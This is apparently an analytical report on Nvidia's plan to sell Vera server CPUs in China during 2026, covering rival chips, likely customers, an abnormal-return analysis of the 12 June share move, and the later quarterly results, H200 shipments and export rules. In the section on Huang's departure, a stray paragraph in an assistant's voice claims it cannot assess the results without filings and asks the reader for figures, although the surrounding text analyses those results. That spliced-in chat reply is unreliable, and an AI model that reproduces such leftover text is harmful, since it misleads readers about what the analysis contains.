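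A Chinese accelerator would normally have to use PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards, to connect to Vera. NVLink-C2C is about seven times as fast as PCIe 6.0, the version Vera supports, according to 快科技. The gap would be wider with an older card, because a connection runs only as fast as its slower end. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* notes that Huawei offers one of its accelerator cards with PCIe 5.0. PCIe 5.0 is half as fast as PCIe 6.0, so that card's connection would be about one-fourteenth as fast as NVLink-C2C.

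Chinese suppliers are also building their own complete systems. Huawei connects its accelerators through a protocol called UnifiedBus (RCR Wireless' *Huawei unveils new offering for AI infra at Shanghai event*). According to Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba has a networking chip that links 64 of its Zhenwu accelerators, and had shipped more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips when it announced the new system. Engineers have tuned the drivers and scheduling software for such servers to the CPUs already in them. This is probably what Reuters' source meant by the difficulty of migrating work built around domestic AI chips.

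The slower connection matters much less if Vera is in a separate server, because the commands and results that pass between it and the accelerators over the network are often just a few lines of text. Standalone Vera servers don't use the direct link to a GPU, so a rack of them could work with Huawei's accelerators almost as easily as with Nvidia's.

But a faster CPU saves a smaller share of a job's total time when the AI chip is slow. If Vera ran the code 1.8 times as fast in the coding-agent tests by Raj and colleagues, the job would take 11–17% less time with the weaker Nvidia GPU and up to 29% less with the H200. Chinese AI chips were generally slower than the H200, so companies using them would have less reason to pay extra for Vera.

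### The alternatives in 2026

| CPU | Architecture | Supply | Main political risk for a Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | Arm | August at the earliest | Action by either government |
| Intel Xeon | x86 | Waits of up to six months in February | Pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips |
| AMD EPYC | x86 | Waits of eight to ten weeks in February | Pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips |
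| Huawei Kunpeng 950 | Arm | Launch planned for 2026 | US limits on Huawei's manufacturing |
| Alibaba Yitian 710 | Arm | In Alibaba's data centres since 2021 | US limits on making advanced chips for China |

Intel and AMD had a great advantage because customers could keep their software. Their chips were probably cheaper too. AMD listed the EPYC 9755 at $12,984 when it launched the chip in 2024, compared with more than $20,000 for a Vera. At those prices, 30% more sandbox throughput would not justify buying Vera unless the buyer valued finishing each task faster.

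If the shortage had raised the EPYC's price by 40%, as it has for some server CPUs in China, the EPYC would cost about $18,200. Vera would then cost only about 10% more, and its extra throughput could be worth the difference. But Vera uses a different type of memory from x86 servers, so a company that had stocked up on ordinary server memory could not use that stock with Vera.

Huawei's Kunpeng 950 was the closest Chinese alternative for companies willing to use Arm. Huawei planned versions with 96 and 192 cores, each core running two tasks at once. Forrester expected the chip in the first quarter of 2026, while Wccftech gave the fourth. Huawei (2026) presented the TaiShan 950 SuperPoD, a system designed around the Kunpeng 950, to international customers at a trade show in March, but that doesn't establish that large numbers were available.

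Kunpeng could even benefit from Nvidia's efforts to sell Vera, because a company that had moved its software to Arm for Vera would have done much of the work needed to use Huawei's chips. If Beijing later blocked Vera, that company would find it easier to switch to Kunpeng.

Alibaba's processors were mainly an option for Alibaba. ByteDance and Tencent had little reason to depend on a competitor for their CPUs, and the Yitian 710 was five years old. According to The Standard's *Alibaba unveils next gen chip for agentic AI company*, Alibaba introduced a newer server CPU for AI agents, the XuanTie C950, in March 2026, but it uses a third architecture, RISC-V. Programs compiled for Yitian or Vera would need recompiling again to run on it.

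### The work Vera could win

Agent sandboxes are Vera's best opportunity, especially at companies that train coding agents with reinforcement learning. Most sandboxes last only as long as one task, so a company can add Vera servers alongside its x86 ones and send each new task to whichever suits it, without moving a running service. Python and the usual Linux tools already work on Arm, but engineers would have to rebuild training tasks that come packaged for x86.

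Chinese cloud companies might also use Vera for data analysis. ByteDance built its own data warehouse software on ClickHouse, the database in which Vera did especially well in Phoronix's tests. ByteDance looks like the most promising Chinese customer overall. It was still on Nvidia's list of prospective users in May, it has large data centres abroad, and rising x86 prices were already increasing its costs. Alibaba could adopt Vera with less effort but had more alternatives of its own.

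Vera was much less likely to replace the CPUs in ordinary rented servers or in machines with Chinese accelerators. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia's Vera targets AI server growth, with CSP adoption the key test*, argued that Nvidia needed cloud providers to adopt the chip at scale to challenge Intel and AMD. Agent work alone could still support sizeable sales. The 13,750 processors in the middle case have about 1.2 million cores and could run one sandbox on each. A few large AI developers could conceivably use that many, but only if Vera became a regular part of their training systems.

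## How much of the share-price rise was due to the Vera news?

Very little of the rise was due to the Vera news, and possibly none. Nvidia's shares were up 0.62% before the US market opened on 12 June 2026, in line with futures on the two main US stock indexes, which were up 0.55% and 0.70%. Nvidia's gain had disappeared by the first trade of the regular session.

If the rise had lasted, it would have added about $30 billion to Nvidia's market value. Even on generous assumptions, Vera sales in China in the middle case would have been worth less than a sixth of that to shareholders.

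### The share price on 12 June

Premarket trading is electronic trading in US shares before the exchanges open at 9:30 a.m. New York time, when few shares change hands. Nvidia closed at $204.87 on 11 June. Webull's *Chinese Customers Can Now Order NVIDIA's Vera CPUs*, republished from the news service Benzinga, gave a premarket price of $206.13. The article's opening described the rise as "nearly 1%", which implies a price of almost $207. The two figures could both be right if they come from different times that morning.

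The rise was smaller at first. At 4:19 a.m. New York time, *NVDA Stock Heads For Fourth Week In Red* (Malik, 2026) reported a gain of 0.3%. The German article about a business worth billions had appeared at 3:59 a.m., according to wallstreetONLINE's timestamp, one minute before Nasdaq premarket trading normally starts. Any share price in its original version would therefore have had to come from overnight or European trading.

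Another German site, finanzen.net, put the Vera news and the rising share price in the same headline (*Comeback in China?*, 2026), so readers could easily think the news caused the rise.

Nvidia opened regular trading on 12 June at $204.86, a cent below the previous day's close, according to StatMuse (2026). The shares traded between $203.44 and $207.07. They closed at $205.19, up 32 cents or 0.16%, according to Fund Library's *NVIDIA Corporation* (2026). Nvidia ended the week nine cents higher, avoiding the fourth weekly loss in a row that Malik had expected.

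The table shows the closing prices around the announcement. US markets were closed on 19 June.

| Date | Close | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | $204.87 | +2.2% |
| 12 June | $205.19 | +0.2% |
| 15 June | $212.45 | +3.5% |
| 16 June | $207.41 | −2.4% |
| 17 June | $204.65 | −1.3% |
| 18 June | $210.69 | +3.0% |
| 22 June | $208.65 | −1.0% |

The 3.5% gain on Monday 15 June is unlikely to have been a delayed reaction to the Vera news. The Reuters story was available before the market opened on Friday, so traders had a full day to act on it. The shares were also back below their 11 June close by Wednesday.

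Intel's share price shows no sign that investors expected Vera to take much of Intel's business in China. The shares rose 6.5% to $124.57 on 12 June, according to Fund Library's *Intel Corporation* (2026). This is weak evidence because the shares were so volatile that other news could easily have hidden a small loss caused by Vera. Barchart counted 52 moves of more than 5% in a year, or about one trading day in five.

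### Subtracting the market's move

An abnormal return is the part of a share's move that remains after subtracting what the market's move would predict. Economists use it to estimate how much a piece of news affected a share price:

abnormal return = share's move − (beta × market's move)

Beta measures how strongly a share usually moves with the market. When the market rises 1%, a share with a beta of 1 tends to rise 1%, and a share with a beta of 2 tends to rise 2%. The simplest version of the calculation is to set beta to 1 and subtract the market's move from the share's move.

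For the premarket price, the market's move has to be measured with futures, which are contracts on the future value of an index and trade almost around the clock. Nasdaq futures were up 0.55%, which leaves Nvidia with an abnormal return of 0.07 percentage points, or about 14 cents a share. S&P 500 futures were up 0.70%, which leaves an abnormal return of −0.08 points.

Google Finance's *NVIDIA Corp* listed Nvidia's beta as 2.22 in late September 2026. With that beta, a 0.70% rise in the S&P 500 would predict a rise of about 1.55% in Nvidia, so the abnormal return was −0.93 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for both indexes and for the closing prices. The index changes at the close come from Valetkevitch and Cherian's *US STOCKS-Wall Street ends higher as SpaceX's market debut dominates*.

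| Nvidia's move | Market's move | Abnormal return with a beta of 1 | Abnormal return with a beta of 2.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket, +0.62% | Nasdaq futures, +0.55% | +0.07 points | −0.60 points |
| Premarket, +0.62% | S&P 500 futures, +0.70% | −0.08 points | −0.93 points |
| Close, +0.16% | Nasdaq Composite, +0.31% | −0.15 points | −0.53 points |
| Close, +0.16% | S&P 500, +0.50% | −0.34 points | −0.95 points |

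Only one of the eight results is positive, and it is tiny. For the higher beta, the S&P 500 rows are the better guide because data providers usually calculate beta against that index.

The value of 2.22 is uncertain because it dates from more than three months after the Vera news, and the size of Nvidia's share-price moves relative to the market's varied a lot from day to day. The shares rose about 1.3 times as much as the S&P 500 on 11 June and 2.7 times as much on 18 June.

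But the conclusion does not depend on the exact beta. Against S&P 500 futures, Nvidia's abnormal return is negative for any beta above 0.89, and a chip designer's shares rarely move less than the market. If the rise was 1%, as "nearly 1%" might suggest, the abnormal return is 0.30 percentage points with a beta of 1 and negative with a beta above about 1.4.

This method slightly understates any gain in Nvidia's shares from the Vera news. Nvidia is a large part of both indexes, so such a gain would also have raised the market move that the calculation subtracts. If Nvidia made up 8% of an index, for example, a 1% rise in its shares would lift the index by only 0.08%.

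The negative results are not evidence that the Vera news lowered the share price. Nvidia had been lagging other chip companies for months and could have lagged again on 12 June for the same reasons, even without the Reuters report.

### Other news that morning

Investors were mainly following the war between the United States and Iran. On 11 June, President Trump cancelled planned strikes a few hours before they were due and said the two countries could sign a peace deal that weekend, according to The Standard's *Wall Street indexes jump Trump says strikes against Iran canceled*. The S&P 500 rose 1.75% that day, and Nvidia rose 2.2%. Semiconductor shares as a whole rose much more, by 7.9%, their biggest daily gain since April 2025, according to CBA Newsroom's *Wall St indexes jump as strikes against Iran cancelled* (2026).

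Hopes for a deal grew on 12 June. Iranian media said the draft would lift oil sanctions and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route for much of the Gulf's oil (Trading Economics, *US Stocks Rise on SpaceX Debut and Iran Hopes*, 2026). Oil prices fell more than 3% that day (Reuters, *Stocks rise as SpaceX makes market debut; oil slides on Gulf*, 2026).

Cheaper oil helps technology shares indirectly, by reducing the risk of inflation and therefore of higher interest rates, which lower the present value of profits expected years from now. Interest rates were a particular concern that week because the Federal Reserve was about to hold its first policy meeting under Kevin Warsh, and traders saw a 55% chance of a rate increase by December.

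SpaceX also began trading on 12 June, in the largest stock market listing in US history. Valetkevitch and Cherian reported that some analysts blamed part of the recent weakness in share prices on investors selling other holdings to make room for SpaceX. If so, that selling may have eased once SpaceX was trading, which could have helped Nvidia's shares regardless of the Vera news.

The Benzinga article attributed Nvidia's rise mainly to investors moving back into large technology companies, and described the Vera report as "adding to the positive sentiment". The abnormal returns fit the shift into technology companies better than they fit the Vera report.

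### What the rise was worth

Nvidia had 24.2 billion shares outstanding in May 2026, so a rise of $1.26 per share added $30.5 billion to a market value of about $4.96 trillion. By the close, the rise had shrunk to 32 cents per share, or $7.7 billion.

Comparing these sums with Vera's prospects in China requires an estimate of what investors would pay for the extra profit. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia's operating profit was 66% of its revenue, and it paid about 17% of its pre-tax income in tax. At those rates, it would keep about 55 cents of each dollar of Vera revenue. Its shares traded at 31.4 times its yearly earnings on 12 June, according to Webull, so each dollar of lasting yearly profit would add about $31 to its market value.

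The table applies these figures to the three sales cases for Vera's first year in China. The last column assumes that Nvidia would have sold 80% of the chips elsewhere if it had not sold them in China.

| Case | Yearly revenue | Yearly profit after tax | Market value if all sales were new | Market value if a fifth were new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $36m | $20m | $0.6bn | $0.1bn |
| Middle | $275m | $150m | $4.7bn | $0.9bn |
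| High | $1.1bn | $600m | $19bn | $3.8bn |

The middle case would justify a rise of 19 cents per share at most, or 4 cents if Nvidia would have sold most of the chips to other buyers anyway. These estimates are high because they assume that Vera is as profitable as Nvidia's other products, although CPU margins are probably lower, and that the sales would continue for many years and grow as fast as the rest of the company. In June, investors also had to allow for the possibility that the sales would never happen.

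Nvidia would have needed about $1.8 billion of new Vera revenue from China every year to justify the full $30.5 billion, about a third of what Chinese cloud and internet companies probably spent on server CPUs in 2026. If only a fifth of its Vera sales in China were new revenue, it would have needed total sales of almost $9 billion a year, more than those companies' entire estimated spending on server CPUs.

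Optimistic assumptions could still give a value of $30 billion. If Nvidia won the same share of CPU spending in China as it expected worldwide, it would earn more than $4 billion a year there, worth about $69 billion by the same method. Winning that share would have required ample supply and much faster adoption than a planned trial of 300 servers suggested.

Investors might also have valued Vera as a way to keep Chinese customers for future GPU sales. If Vera raised expected GPU revenue by $200 million a year, as in the earlier example, that would add about $3.4 billion to Nvidia's market value, or 14 cents per share.

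### Two much larger moves in June

Nvidia's shares had moved about ten times as much on each of two earlier days that month. On 1 June, they rose 6.3%, adding about $320 billion to the company's market value. On 5 June, they fell 6.2%, reducing its market value by slightly more than that amount.

Barchart attributed the rise on 1 June to Huang's speech at Computex, a technology trade show in Taipei. He presented RTX Spark, Nvidia's first main processor for Windows laptops and small desktops, and said that Vera Rubin was in full production. Moves in other companies' shares fit this explanation. Intel fell about 5% and AMD about 4%, while Arm, whose technology RTX Spark uses, rose 12%.

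Investors had marked Intel's shares down when Nvidia entered its PC market, but they did not do so on 12 June, after Reuters reported that Nvidia was selling server CPUs to Intel's Chinese customers. The PC announcement was firmer than the Reuters report and came from Nvidia itself, with more than 30 laptop models planned for the autumn.

Barchart gave two reasons for the fall on 5 June. A strong US jobs report had made interest rate cuts less likely, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had invited Huang to testify about Nvidia's business in China and its compliance with export controls. Both pieces of news came on the same day, so the share price alone cannot show how much each contributed. The same problem applies to 12 June, when either the Vera report or a possible peace agreement could have moved the shares.

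### What a small reaction can and cannot show

A single premarket price is weak evidence of the effect of news. With few buyers and sellers, one modest trade can move the price by several cents, and the latest trade may be at either the buyers' or the sellers' price. Benzinga also did not give the exact times of its share and futures prices. A gap of even a few minutes between them could account for an abnormal return of 0.07 or −0.08 points, which is only 14 to 16 cents per share.

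The closing price is more reliable because investors traded about 112 million Nvidia shares during the regular session. But it also reflects the day's other news, so it is harder to connect with Vera.

The larger problem is that Nvidia's ordinary price movements are far bigger than any plausible effect of Vera sales in China. From 4 May to 11 June, the shares moved up or down by an average of 2.2% a day, equal to roughly $110 billion at the 11 June price. They moved by more than 0.6% on 25 of those 28 trading days. The $4.7 billion value of the middle case is less than a twentieth of an average day's move, so nobody could have seen a gain of that size in the share price.

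Investors may also have already expected the sales. Share prices respond to the difference between the news and what investors had assumed. If investors had thought the middle case was 60% likely and the Reuters story raised that to 80%, Nvidia's value would have increased by only $0.9 billion, or 0.02%.

There was good reason to expect some sales. Nvidia had named Alibaba and ByteDance as Vera customers in March, and in May Huang had indicated that Nvidia's estimate of a $200 billion CPU market included China. In a note of 26 May, XTB (2026) called China's inclusion the biggest surprise for the market. The German article *Nvidia hinkt dem Chipboom hinterher* ("Nvidia is lagging behind the chip boom", 2026) also said that Vera now had to produce results. Reuters then added only the first details about orders and delivery.

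Any surprise among investors at the inclusion of China did not obviously lift Nvidia's shares at the time either. Huang made his remark on a Saturday, and the shares fell 0.2% on the next trading day, 26 May. The remark may still have supported the price, since the shares could have fallen further without it.

By the morning of the report, sentiment about Nvidia among small investors on Stocktwits, a social network for traders, had dropped from "bearish" to "extremely bearish", Malik wrote. Users were frustrated that Nvidia had gained only 10% since the start of the year, while a fund holding a range of semiconductor shares had gained 95%. Professional analysts were much more hopeful. Their average price target, according to Webull, was $323.83, about 57% above the premarket price.

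The Vera news gave neither group much reason to change its mind. Malik suggested the news could be a positive signal, but he described Vera, which is a CPU, as an AI accelerator. Anyone who relied on that description might have thought Nvidia had found a way to resume its much larger GPU business in China, which would have justified a far bigger rise than 0.62%.

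## Did the China sales appear in Nvidia's results?

Nvidia's results showed GPU sales to China but no Vera sales there. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products, the family that includes the H200. It then stopped shipping them. By early December, no known report confirmed that Nvidia had delivered any Vera CPUs to a Chinese customer.

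Nvidia may still have sold some Vera CPUs in China. It does not publish Vera revenue by country, and any plausible amount would be too small to notice in its accounts.

### The results of August and November

Nvidia published results twice between the Reuters report and early December. On 26 August, it reported revenue of $96.2 billion for a quarter that ended before the earliest date for Vera deliveries. On 17 November, it reported $115.8 billion for the next quarter, the first in which Vera sales to China could have appeared.

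| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Data centre revenue | Total compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2026 | $96.2bn | $89.0bn | +106% |
| 25 October 2026 | $115.8bn | $107.6bn | +103% |
| 31 January 2027 (forecast) | $130.0bn | Not given | About +90% |

Analysts had expected about $109.1 billion for the October quarter, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Nvidia would therefore have beaten their estimate without any H200 sales to China. Its shares rose more than 4% in late trading on 17 November, although it had just given up a product line that brought in $2.4 billion in a quarter.

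The forecast for the January quarter implies revenue growth of 12%, partly because that quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Average weekly revenue would rise by about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. The end of H200 sales to China accounts for part of the slowdown. Without those sales in the October quarter's figure, weekly revenue would grow by about 6%.

Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth in fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%, which would take revenue from the $424 billion it expects in fiscal 2027 to about $740 billion. On the November earnings call, chief financial officer Colette Kress also repeated that CPU revenue should more than double in fiscal 2028, according to the Chinese translation in 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). If CPU revenue reaches Nvidia's forecast of about $20 billion in fiscal 2027, it would exceed $40 billion in fiscal 2028, or a little over 5% of the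 company's revenue.

The November results do not show whether Nvidia was on course for the $20 billion. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), they divide data centre revenue by type of customer, with $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Neither figure separates CPU revenue from GPU revenue.

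### How H200 sales to China began and ended

Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to China when it began offering Vera there in June. On 15 July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible, even though Washington had licensed more buyers.

Beijing partly relented over the following weeks. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside mainland China, to help domestic chipmakers, but allowed them to ship it to Hong Kong.

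By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a republished Reuters article. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

On the 17 November call, Kress gave the $2.4 billion figure and said "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

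Her figure of $2.4 billion fits the reports of small shipments. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, it would pay for 80,000 H200s, enough for eight companies to receive 10,000 each. It cannot include most of the chips in Hong Kong, because divided among all 600,000 it would be only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Nvidia may still have owned most of those chips at the end of October, or the count of 600,000 may be too high.

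If Nvidia did own them, its problem was milder than the one it had with unsold H20s, because demand for Hopper GPUs was strong elsewhere. Kress said cloud customers were renewing multi-year rental contracts for them at up to twice the original price.

The $2.4 billion was about half of what Nvidia had earned from the H20 in the quarter to April 2025, and more than twice what Vera would earn in its first year in China in the high case. As far as anyone has reported, the first new Nvidia data centre chips to reach Chinese customers after June were GPUs, whose sales there were supposed to be frozen when Nvidia turned to CPUs.

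The profit was probably less impressive. The 25% US tariff would have cost Nvidia $600 million if it applied to the full price and Nvidia could not pass any of it on to customers.

### No confirmed Vera delivery

No report after June appears to confirm a Vera delivery to a Chinese customer, results from the planned 300-server trial, or a larger order. AsiaOne's article of 18 November, the latest detailed account of Nvidia's business in China, does not mention Vera.

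Nvidia was selling the chip in other countries by then. Its November release, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), announced that Oracle's cloud customers could now use Vera CPUs. It also named nine companies that were building with Vera:

- CoreWeave, Meta, Nebius, Nscale, OpenAI and Verda, which were new to the list
- Amazon's cloud business, Oracle and SpaceX's AI business, which Nvidia had named before

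None of the nine is Chinese, although Nvidia's earlier lists had included Alibaba and ByteDance.

The Chinese customers' absence is weak evidence that they had lost interest. Meta had dropped off the May list but was back in November with plans to expand its use of the chip. Nvidia also had a reason not to advertise Chinese customers in this release, because it announced a new committee to oversee export controls the same day.

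The lack of news about the trial is also easy to explain. If the servers arrived in the autumn, engineers could still have been testing them in December. Cloud companies rarely announce which processors they have tested and rejected.

The lack of news reports is much stronger evidence against the high case, in which Chinese companies buy 55,000 Veras in a year. Those would fill 27,500 two-processor servers, which several manufacturers and distributors would have to know about. Reuters found out about a trial of 300 servers before it began, so it or the Taiwanese trade press would probably have noticed orders almost a hundred times as large.

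Supply may also have held sales back. Kress said in November that AI agents had pushed CPU demand far above supply. According to 东方财富网's summary of the call, Nvidia allocates its products mainly to customers whose data centres and funding are ready, and charges everyone the same prices. ByteDance or Alibaba could meet both conditions abroad. But if the pricing policy applies to Vera, Chinese companies could not have added to Nvidia's total revenue by paying extra for scarce chips.

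### What the November forecast excluded

The $130 billion forecast excluded Nvidia's sales of data centre processors to China, but not its other sales there. Nvidia wrote in its outlook that it "is not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China".

Some reports shortened this condition in a way that changed its meaning. *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) gives the full condition in the body, but its opening summary describes the forecast as "excluding China". Kress used a third version on the call, the narrowest of the three.

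| Where the wording appeared | Wording | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's written outlook | "any Data Center compute revenue from China" | All data centre processors, apparently including Vera |
| Kress on the call | "any licenced Hopper data centre products" | The H200 and related products |
| Summary of Wraight's article | "excluding China" | Everything Nvidia sells to China |

The forecast still includes Chinese sales of gaming and workstation products, which made up much of the $4.55 billion that Chinese customers spent in the quarter to April 2026. An investor who thought the forecast left out all of China might wrongly add that money to the $130 billion and overestimate revenue by several billion dollars.

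It is less clear whether the outlook included CPU sales to China. Taken literally, "compute" in the written outlook covers any data-centre processor, which would mean Nvidia had assumed no Vera revenue from China. Kress's version could include that revenue, because Vera is not a Hopper product and probably does not need a licence. The written outlook is the better guide because Nvidia drafted it to define what the forecast includes. Even so, "from China" may not cover sales to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, particularly if a Taiwanese manufacturer supplied the servers.

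Nvidia had also forecast zero earlier in the year, while it was trying to use its H200 licences, so the forecast also does not mean that it had decided not to sell.

How Nvidia treated Vera's China sales makes no practical difference to its forecast total. Nvidia gave the forecast a margin of 3%, or $3.9 billion, in each direction. In the high case, Vera would bring in about $275 million a quarter from China, or 7% of that margin.

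The $35 billion of RTX PRO 5500 cards that Chinese companies ordered in October could matter more. The card is officially a workstation product, so its sales may fall outside the excluded category even though the buyers plan to run AI models on it, as Stan reported. If Nvidia fills 5–10% of the orders, it will take in $1.8–3.5 billion in revenue. But it told customers to expect only samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, so most of this revenue should arrive in fiscal 2028.

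### The export rules of 16 November

The US government issued new export rules on Monday 16 November, the day before Nvidia's results, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Chinese companies already needed a licence to put advanced AI chips in their own data centres abroad, and the new rules made it less certain that they could keep renting such chips from foreign cloud operators.

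It is unclear whether these rules apply to CPUs. If they use the performance limits in the Commerce Department's May guidance, they do not cover servers that contain only Vera chips, because Vera's estimated computing power is well below the lowest limit. A rule that controlled access to whole data centres, whatever chips they used, could cover those servers.

The rules could reduce demand for Vera even if they do not cover it. A company that loses access to rented GPUs in Malaysia would run fewer AI agents there and need fewer CPUs to execute their code. It could move the work to China, but it would probably use Chinese accelerators there, and its purchases of American CPUs would attract more attention from Beijing.

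### Whether Huang's departure changed the China strategy

I can't say whether the China sales appeared in Nvidia's results without the company's financial filings for the period. If you share the relevant figures, I can write the paragraph from them.

Huang had been the main advocate of selling to China. He spent months lobbying for the H200 licences and said in an April podcast interview that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. Five days after he left, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chip.

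Nvidia could have stopped sending H200s under Huang too, although the timing suggests a change of strategy. There was little point in sending more when 600,000 were already in Hong Kong and Beijing was refusing to let most of them into the mainland. Kress also knew the policy well, having been chief financial officer throughout Nvidia's attempts to return to China.

The board's new committee on national security and export controls is better evidence of a lasting change. Its members will include independent directors, outside advisers and lawyers, and it will work more closely with US agencies. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, Nvidia's first chairman, as saying "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

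Neither he nor Kress is reported to have announced a change in Vera sales. But the committee could make Nvidia more careful about them, because some of the rules that might apply to the chip are unclear. It is responsible for the company's relations with Washington, so it might want the Commerce Department to confirm in writing that Vera needs no licence. A new chief executive may also be less willing than Huang to argue for the sales in public.

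### What the published accounts cannot show

Nvidia's accounts could include Vera sales to China, but no one outside the company could identify them without a sales figure for that product in that country. Kress gave such a figure for Hopper products in November, though none is known for Vera.

Nvidia's total sales to Chinese customers can't be used to measure Vera sales in China, because Vera would be a very small part of the total. The table compares the three sales cases for Vera with the $4.55 billion that Chinese customers spent in the quarter to April 2026.

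| Case | Vera revenue per quarter | Compared with China revenue in the April quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $9m | 0.2% |
| Middle | $69m | 1.5% |
| High | $275m | 6.0% |

China revenue often changes by more than this for other reasons. In the April quarter, it was more than $1.2 billion above the average of the previous three quarters, without Vera or any significant sales of AI GPUs. Even in the high case, Vera would add less than 25% of that amount.

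H200 sales make Vera sales even harder to detect in the October quarter. If Nvidia's other sales to Chinese customers stayed at their April level, the $2.4 billion of Hopper products would have raised the total to about $7 billion. Subtracting the Hopper sales would leave a mix of gaming cards, workstation products, networking equipment and perhaps some CPUs. The China total would also exclude any Vera servers that Chinese companies bought from Dell or another American manufacturer.

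Meeting or missing the $20 billion CPU forecast would not show whether Nvidia made the China sales either. Nvidia could meet it without selling anything to China, or miss it because of a factory delay even if Chinese customers received every chip they had ordered. Better evidence would have to come from the Chinese cloud companies or the manufacturers that build their servers.
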